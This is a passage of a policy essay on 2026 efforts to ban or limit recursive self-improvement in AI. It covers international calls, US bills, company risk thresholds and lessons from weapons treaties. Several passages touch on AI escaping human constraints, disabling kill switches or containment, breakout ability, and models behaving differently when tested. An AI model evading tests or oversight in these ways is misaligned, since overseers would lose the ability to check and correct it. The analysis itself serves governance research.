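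The Finnish version lists the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. A day later, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. British prime minister Andy Burnham wanted to broker a global agreement himself during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Within a week of the launch, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed, according to AI Safety Connect.

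This is weak evidence of what rivals would accept. Few of the signatories host a company that could build the most capable models, so they would give up little strategic advantage under almost any rule. They do care about the civilian value of AI, since they insist in the text that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A low cap on capability might therefore be unpopular with them too.

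### Calls to limit self-improvement

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and he called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later, he published an open letter describing companies' voluntary self-regulation as "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted the countries that host frontier companies to verify AI capabilities and make companies report serious incidents. He also asked the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition would not weaken both (Global Issues, 2026, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*).

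The letter also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supports the request and adds that governments should invest in the hardware needed to verify a deal between the United States and China. Türk cannot require any state to act, and "limit" could mean anything from a small reduction to a complete stop.

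On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, civil society groups made the same demand in the *Statement on RSI 2026*. Two of its three organisers also run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which endorsed no particular prohibition, but this time they put a limit on one property first.

The proposed method relies on thresholds that AI companies already use to judge when AI-driven research becomes dangerous. Governments would turn these into a common threshold and have an independent party verify it. An authority with legal powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors, not companies, would decide what to test. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, but no government had.

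The leaders' call and the civil society statement appeared in the same week and dealt with the same fears. The call, which mentions thresholds but not self-improvement, drew far more powerful supporters. But its demands are also much more modest, so the way it describes the danger may have had little to do with that support.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

Less than four weeks remain before the Global Call's deadline for an agreement on red lines, and governments will almost certainly miss it.

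Six countries, including France and Canada, signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Competing companies were willing to sign the same safety text, but it does not restrict any AI property or level of capability.

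UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks, in a speech that the United Nations published in 2026. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if they meet his deadline, the framework will arrive almost a year later than the Global Call wanted. It might also contain no red lines, since countries can manage risks through testing and reporting alone.

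### Bills in the US Congress

Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve or autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Companies could then do self-improving research with a permit, so the ban would work more like a licensing system.

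The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, regulate advanced chips and receive reports from independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Khanna, a California Democrat, would combine the property ban with general controls on frontier AI, as ControlAI does. Unlike *A Narrow Path*, his summary does not mention a cap on general ability.

Employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. The penalty for disabling logging matters because inspectors would struggle to check a ban on self-improvement without logs.

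At the end of September, Khanna had shared a summary of the bill with the broadcaster CNBC but had not introduced it, and there seem to be no reports that he has since. Only the full text could supply the definition that determines how much AI help with research the bill would forbid.

Most published criticism concerns a broader bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to disempower humanity. For violations, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

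The bill caps capability and also bans specific properties. It prohibits any system with a "precursor" trait, the first listed being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw systems companies already use, because the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate research. The bill covers possession and funding as well as development, and its criminal penalties apply to recklessness as well as intent. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

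Khanna's summary is less vulnerable to the main objection because it describes what a model does, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill covers what a model could do. Under Khanna's version, a company might be allowed to keep a model that could automate research if it used the model for something else. But any ban of this kind faces the objection that "self-improvement" needs a definition. It also faces a broader objection from Salib, who warns that rules against self-improvement could hold back useful work, including work that would make AI safer, and distract people from more serious dangers.

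Casar, who has already tried a broader bill, thinks narrower wording would help win support. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, and in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" against unchecked self-improvement that might win Republican votes. That support is only a hope so far. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much support the broader bill would get when he and Sanders announced it.

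Republicans have so far joined bills that ban neither a property nor a level of capability. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop later models by themselves, according to Whitesides' office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Federal evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government how much of their AI development happens without human review. Those figures would help fill the gap in public data that makes it hard to set a limit on AI-directed research, but the bill would not restrict that research.

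The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is stronger. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to obey. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues in comments published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers who can stop their agents will ship products faster and win more customers. This argument is harder to make for a ban on self-improvement, because such a ban takes away something companies already use.

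### What China has committed to

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This commits China to regulating AI, but not to banning any property or capping capability. Future standards could include a rule on self-improvement.

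The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

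The essay makes it more plausible that the Chinese government would restrain self-improving AI out of self-interest. But it does not commit the government to anything, and a government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might also conclude that it must achieve one before its rivals do. The Chinese government also did not adopt the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing in 2024.

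In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This supports the view that rivals will accept a specific restriction while they compete over everything else. But neither country was openly seeking to give AI that control, and they set up no inspections. Both would sacrifice far more by giving up automated research.

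### What companies have asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon develop itself without human involvement, and said the industry needed a "brake pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). It feared that small faults in today's models could compound as models built their successors. Anthropic thought slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but it did not offer to stop alone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to take part.

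In a July letter called Pacing the Frontier, AI company employees asked the US government for help with pacing tools. The number of signatories grew from 1,134 to about 1,350, the figure given in Forrest's *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence*. They included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists.

Company leaders had been more cautious about the Global Call in 2025. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that some prominent employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but their chief executives did not. The Global Call proposes government prohibitions, while the 2026 letter proposes that governments develop the ability to slow down, which commits a company to nothing until someone uses it. The incidents of July 2026 may also have changed some minds, although the letter appeared the same month.

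Martin explains why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, who all backed restraint in September, spoke of pacing rather than a pause. Many people in the industry believe that someone will eventually build any technology that is possible, so they hope to gain enough time for safeguards and do not expect to prevent it. That belief conflicts with a permanent property ban and fits better with a temporary one like Khanna's.

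### The companies' own thresholds

The largest developers already have written thresholds for automated AI research. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that speed for several months. OpenAI committed to halt development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

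Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet that definition, as the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) recounts.

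These thresholds are far apart. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, OpenAI's Critical level would require a new generation every four weeks. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would shorten the 20 weeks only to between ten and eleven. The two measures differ, but a laboratory could evidently reach Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's. Governments building a common threshold from company policies, as the civil society statement proposes, would first have to choose between the two.

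All three companies set thresholds based on what AI can do or how much it speeds up research, and none forbids AI from improving AI. The thresholds also hold only if the companies are willing to keep them.

### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement condemning Anthropic's activities, particularly its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. The signatories include the author Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, and Nobel laureates and Fields medallists. They want to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject what they call its "reckless bid for technological dominance".

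Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. According to the institute, Anthropic disclosed in the filing that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. The institute also accuses the company of dropping promises to pause unsafe development and removing important thresholds for self-improvement when it revised its scaling policy in 2026. Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop its own work on self-improvement and press for a binding law that would stop its competitors too.

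Anthropic's earlier statements partly answer this criticism. Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and the company said in June that a useful slowdown needs several laboratories. A company can consistently favour a rule for everyone and keep competing until it exists. This does not explain why a company would weaken its own safeguards while it waits, which is the more damaging charge. The dispute also shows that the companies' agreement on pacing does little to restrain them, since Anthropic could support it and still be close to crossing its own threshold.

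### Has narrower wording won more support?

| Text | Main supporters | What it would restrict | How it describes the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | More than 27 national leaders | Nothing directly, but states would meet when AI crossed a threshold | Level of capability |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing directly | Neither |
| *Statement on RSI 2026* | 22 organisations | Recursive self-improvement | Property |
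| Pacing the Frontier | About 1,350 company employees | Nothing directly, but it seeks tools for slowing down | Property |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna | Self-improvement and AI that changes its own controls | Property |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A Democrat and a Republican | Nothing, but it would track self-improvement | Property |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence and its precursors | Both |

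No government has signed a limit on self-improvement, and the text that the most leaders have backed refers to capability thresholds. Governments have not accepted capability bans either, and the British government has rejected one on superintelligence. Capability wording has drawn public support, however. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe, gathered more than 100,000 signatures.

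Self-improvement became the main concern of campaigners, company employees and some legislators during 2026, which suggests they find the narrower danger easier to discuss. But support has depended more on how much a text would require. Leaders and companies sign texts that call for testing, monitoring or new tools. When a text would make someone stop doing something valuable, its supporters are mostly campaigners and a few members of Congress, however it describes the danger.

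Nobody has offered the same governments both a property ban and a capability cap with equally strict enforcement, so the payoff model's prediction is untested. A vote on Casar's skinny bill would test it better, particularly if Republicans who had refused the Sanders–Casar bill supported it.

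## How have property bans on other technologies fared?

Nobody has tested a property ban on AI, but governments have restricted particular weapons and kinds of research while leaving the underlying science legal. Those restrictions provide some evidence about which definitions last, what rivals will accept and how cheaters behave.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, defines what it bans by purpose. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it. The wording names no organism, so it also covers organisms that nobody could engineer in 1972. More than 180 countries have joined.

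The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

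This history counts against the hopes that states will comply with an AI ban out of self-interest and that whistleblowers will expose violations. In the payoff model, a state complies partly because the forbidden system might harm the state itself, yet the Soviet government continued its programme after its own weapon had killed Soviet citizens. The programme also employed tens of thousands of people. At the 2% yearly reporting rate assumed earlier for whistleblowers, any hundred of them would probably have exposed it within a year. It stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years, so a closed state can evidently keep many people quiet.

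The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines what it bans by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that use. Unlike the biological convention, it requires members to declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW supervision.

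Inspections did not stop all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Chlorine is especially hard to control because water treatment plants need it.

The chemical convention also lists specific chemicals to guide inspectors. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, were not on those lists until members agreed to add them in 2019. They were already illegal as weapons, though, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose. A ban on breakout ability could similarly combine a broad legal definition with a list of test networks that regulators update as models improve.

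Purpose would be a poor test for self-improvement. Someone who makes nerve gas has a different aim from someone who makes pesticide, but an AI company usually wants a better model to sell, whether it automates its research or employs people to do it.

### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons comes closest to a successful property ban. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons governments consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The protocol forbids members to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are not looking through binoculars or other optical devices. It defines permanent blindness as incurable vision loss that leaves a person with sight worse than 20/200 in both eyes, which means they must stand closer than 20 feet to see what others see from 200.

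The protocol on blinding lasers required armies to give up very little. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable cameras, even if this accidentally blinds someone. The protocol also doesn't prohibit developing or owning a blinding laser. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. There are no inspections, but no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular part of warfare.

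The timing helped because no army depended on blinding lasers, although American companies were developing them and a Chinese company was already marketing one. The lasers also offered little that a rifle did not. In the payoff model, the strategic gain B was small, so weak enforcement was enough.

Automated AI research offers a much larger gain, and leading laboratories already depend on some of it. A ban on AI that designs and trains its successor unaided could still come early, as the laser protocol did, because models don't yet seem able to do this. But a ban covering only models "specifically designed" for breakout would be nearly useless, since models acquire that ability as a by-product of learning to program.

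### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research examines how an organism acquires a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a virus deadlier or more contagious. Restrictions on these experiments are more like a ban on AI self-improvement than the weapons treaties are, because the forbidden work happens in ordinary laboratories and uses the same methods as valuable permitted work.

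The US government has changed its definition of the dangerous kind several times:

| Date | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | No new federal funding |
| December 2017 | Enhancing a pathogen so that it is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Extra review before funding |
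| May 2024 | Enhancing a pathogen that is likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease, or making it evade existing immunity | Extra review, but the policy never took effect |
| May 2025 | Seeking or achieving any of seven dangerous outcomes with any infectious agent or toxin, if the consequences for society could be significant | Suspension of federal funding |
| July 2026 | Much the same outcomes, with wider coverage of animals and plants, and work that has a substantial risk of achieving them | Ban on federal funding |

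After accidents in federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused research that might be "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous. It expected to replace the pause with a policy in less than a year, but this took more than three. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that it was hard to judge which work the pause covered, because viruses mutate constantly anyway. Officials planned to settle the question with researchers one grant at a time.

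The definition in the US health department's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) was narrower in one way, since a pathogen had to be likely to be both very contagious and very virulent. The framework also exempted work on vaccines or surveillance. A working group of the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisers, objected in *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2022) that this missed less virulent pathogens that could still be a severe threat if they spread widely. For example, a virus that kills one in 1,000 of the people it infects would kill four million if it infected four billion.

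The 2017 rules stopped very little. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for review. According to Reason (2025), the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Critics argue that the 2014 pause and the 2017 rules should both have covered a study of bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the study, reportedly concluded that it met neither policy's definition of covered research.

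The 2024 policy would have widened the definition starting 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared more than ten months after that deadline.

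The list of dangerous outcomes barely changed through these policy changes. It includes making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. HHS had listed nearly the same seven outcomes in 2017 as reasons for extra care. Officials mostly changed which organisms to cover, how likely the outcome had to be, and whether to review the work or ban it. Legislators who agree that AI should not design its successor could have similar trouble deciding how much AI help to allow.

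The 2026 policy has better enforcement than its predecessors. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal might meet the definition, and an independent panel reviews the possible cases. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared harmless. If it audits a full quarter, chosen at random, someone who makes four false declarations has about a 32% chance of avoiding an audit. A researcher whose work may have unexpectedly met the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over concealment. An AI regulator could adopt the duty to stop and report, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

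But the new wording is very broad. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy could impede responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long favoured stricter controls but thinks officials could apply this policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Forty projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

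The ban also applies only to researchers who want federal money. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law, and other countries have not agreed to any ban. Even for this limited ban, the United States took 12 years to arrive at a definition that specialists still find vague. Biologists at least had decades of experience with the organisms. A definition of self-improving AI would probably need revising more often, because the research methods it describes change faster.

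### Autonomous weapons

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. Many campaigners want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control". American military policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. "Human control" can mean several things, as can oversight of AI agents.

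In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. More than 100 states wanted new law, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A clear majority supported a less ambitious proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

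*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons weakened the text. By Thursday evening, they had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the planned protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate", and all three were gone by 3.30. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

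Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States, because it helped Russia weaken earlier drafts. Accounts of the last night mainly describe Russian objections, and delegates heard that the Russian negotiators had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

The consensus rule made failure easy, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same convention produced the laser protocol under the same rule. The potential military advantage of autonomous weapons is far larger than that of blinding lasers was, and armies are already using AI to help choose targets. The forbidden feature is also much harder to see, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

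The majority could write its own treaty elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still does some good without them because every member that clears its mines saves lives, but a ban on self-improving AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the companies able to break it.

### Detection and disclosure

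*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, tries to explain why some weapons are easier to control than others. It argues that an agreement must reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn valuable secrets. How hard this is depends on two features of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is high when the two look different, when countries develop and deploy them differently, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and is cheap to adopt. Inspections of a highly integrated technology are risky for the inspected country because the inspector also sees other weapons and products that depend on it.

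| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | States rely on spying or limited inspections, as with warships and lasers |
| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where agreements usually fail, as with cyber weapons and recent drones |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which they split into periods, making 29 cases. They judged that 23 strongly supported it. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and only one of these, biological weapons, produced an agreement, which had no means of verification. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. These objections reflect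 the conflict between detection and disclosure that the theory predicts.

The theory explains less well why chemical weapons got inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe score modern biological and chemical weapons the same. They rate both as hard to tell apart from civilian technology, little used by armies, and related to large civilian industries. Yet they place biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons among the cases where inspections can work. Much of the difference must have another cause. Governments might have had more political will in the 1990s, or chemical factories might be easier to inspect than biological laboratories.

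A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles but wanted extensive inspections, because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large open pads. American satellites could tell the two apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

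AI companies could similarly make automated research easier to recognise by confining it to registered data centres. But the Soviet Union had its own reason to build silos, because they protected its missiles from attack. An AI company that wanted to cheat would gain nothing from using separate buildings and could run the same research in an ordinary data centre.

### Where the AI properties fall

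For a property ban, an inspector has to distinguish forbidden AI from permitted AI rather than military uses from civilian ones. The same two scales still apply:

| Property | Ease of telling it apart | Depth of integration | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Low, because people and AI direct research on the same chips | Few laboratories do it, but their methods underlie many products | Pathogen research |
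| Breakout ability | Low from outside, higher if inspectors can test the model | High, because programmers and security teams want the same skills | Cyber weapons |
| Unsupervised operation | Very low, because one setting can change it | Very high, because any business can use agents | Armed drones |

A ban on unsupervised operation would be the hardest to verify, because a company can turn off human approval in seconds, in any of the thousands of offices that use AI agents. A factory may need months to switch from civilian to military production.

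Self-improvement is a less clear-cut case. It resembles nuclear technology in that only a few companies can do it at the frontier. But an inspector in an AI laboratory might learn how to build the model that the country's army, banks and hospitals all use, while nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's other weapons. The comparison would be more convincing if governments could limit inspections to research records and keep the model itself secret.

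Breakout ability fits the theory least well. Testing a model through its inputs and outputs can reveal this ability without revealing how the developer built the model, so disclosure may be less of a problem than the model's many uses suggest. The ability is still hard to detect, because a model can behave differently in a test.

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail because of the conflict between detection and disclosure. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, because others can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology. But states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable when an agent breaks into a company's network, but it is much less tolerable for self-improvement, because by the time others noticed the effects, the violator might be too far ahead to stop.

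### Where the comparison fails

It is much harder to verify the destruction of a banned model than of a banned chemical, because software leaves no physical stockpile. The OPCW could weigh nerve gas and watch a furnace destroy it. A company can delete a model in front of an inspector, but another copy may be on a disk elsewhere.

Cheating may also bring an advantage faster with AI than with biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for almost two decades without gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals, so the other members survived failing to detect it. If the AI self-improvement loop became strong, a violation that went unnoticed for even a year could matter far more.

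The older bans may make property bans look easier than they are, because governments tend to give up the weapons they value least. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. AI companies and their governments value automated research much more highly, as the disputes of 2026 show.

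A ban on AI properties has one advantage over the ban on biological weapons, which is that frontier AI research needs large data centres. These are much harder to disguise than the equipment Soviet scientists could use to grow anthrax, which was much like that of an ordinary drug factory.

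## Do property bans work without a limit on general capability?

Frontier AI research is hard to hide because it uses large data centres, which governments could also cap. Some researchers think property bans would fail without such a cap. They argue that dangerous abilities come with general ones, that a model can gain a banned property after it passes inspection, and that a superintelligent system could do harm in ways that nobody foresaw when listing the banned properties.

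### Abilities that nobody asked for

A developer does not choose a model's abilities one at a time. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, as with GPT-6 Astra, a general assistant that OpenAI rated Critical. AI research combines programming, statistics and judgement about experiments, all of which customers want for other purposes.

The argument doesn't extend to running without human oversight, because people decide that, so a government could ban it at any level of capability.

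For the other two properties, the argument implies that a ban can act as a capability cap. If breakout ability follows from general ability, a strictly enforced ban on breakout will halt general progress at whatever level the ability appears, and nobody will know that level until a developer has trained and tested a model that reaches it. Developers can weaken the link between general ability and these properties a little by filtering the training data, though not by much in the case of hacking.

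Finding a banned property after training may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes verifiable deletion of a model as an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions, so even a company that deleted everything could not prove it to a rival government. A few chips can run a frontier model, even though training it may take 10,000 to 100,000.

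Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause such harm, even if it is harmless when its developer finishes training it. The finished model could pass a breakout test, and a buyer who then retrained it or connected it to new tools might never have it tested again.

### Should superintelligence itself be the red line?

One reader objected that the most important red line was missing from the Global Call when its organisers announced it on the forum LessWrong, in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. The reader doubted that bans on self-replication or particular weapons would keep AI systems in check if they acted as independently as people do and surpassed us as far as we surpass animals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly suggests that superintelligence could produce new classes of technology,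 such as new methods of psychological manipulation, that a ban on breakout or self-improvement would not cover.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety, replied that governments also need a red line on the precursors of superintelligence, and that the call included its example about self-improvement for this reason. If nobody can build superintelligence without self-improving AI, a ban on self-improvement also prevents superintelligence, and it applies earlier.

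The reader answered that AI companies already use AI throughout their research, so the ban might have to cover only fully autonomous work, and companies could evade it by having a person approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them. The reader also asked whether the ban would prevent superintelligence or only delay it, even if autonomy could be measured well.

Past trends suggest that a delay is more likely, because people made fast progress before AI could help them much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Over the same period, better methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a standard estimate of threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that this estimate rests on data from 2012 to 2023,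 when AI did little AI research.

Researchers multiply the compute used in training by gains in algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed to get the same results with older methods. If both trends continued under a perfectly enforced ban on self-improvement, effective compute would grow about 12-fold a year, or about 1,900-fold in three years. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence. The ban would block what may be the fastest route there, but developers could still pursue a slower one by adding compute and improving algorithms.

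The reader proposed instead setting the limit by performance on a benchmark of long real-world tasks, such as running a small business or managing a software project. This would directly target a dangerous level of ability, however the developer had reached it. But it is a capability cap, and because it relies on a test, the regulator would learn that a model had crossed the limit only once the model existed.

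The organisers also had to consider who would sign. They said in the same discussion that they had left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. A red line at superintelligence might have done the same.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed alternative to property bans. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the model can do. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

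The main limit is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in 2025, and about a thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that Sacks attributed to today's leading models. The agreement would therefore stop new frontier models, but people could keep using existing ones.

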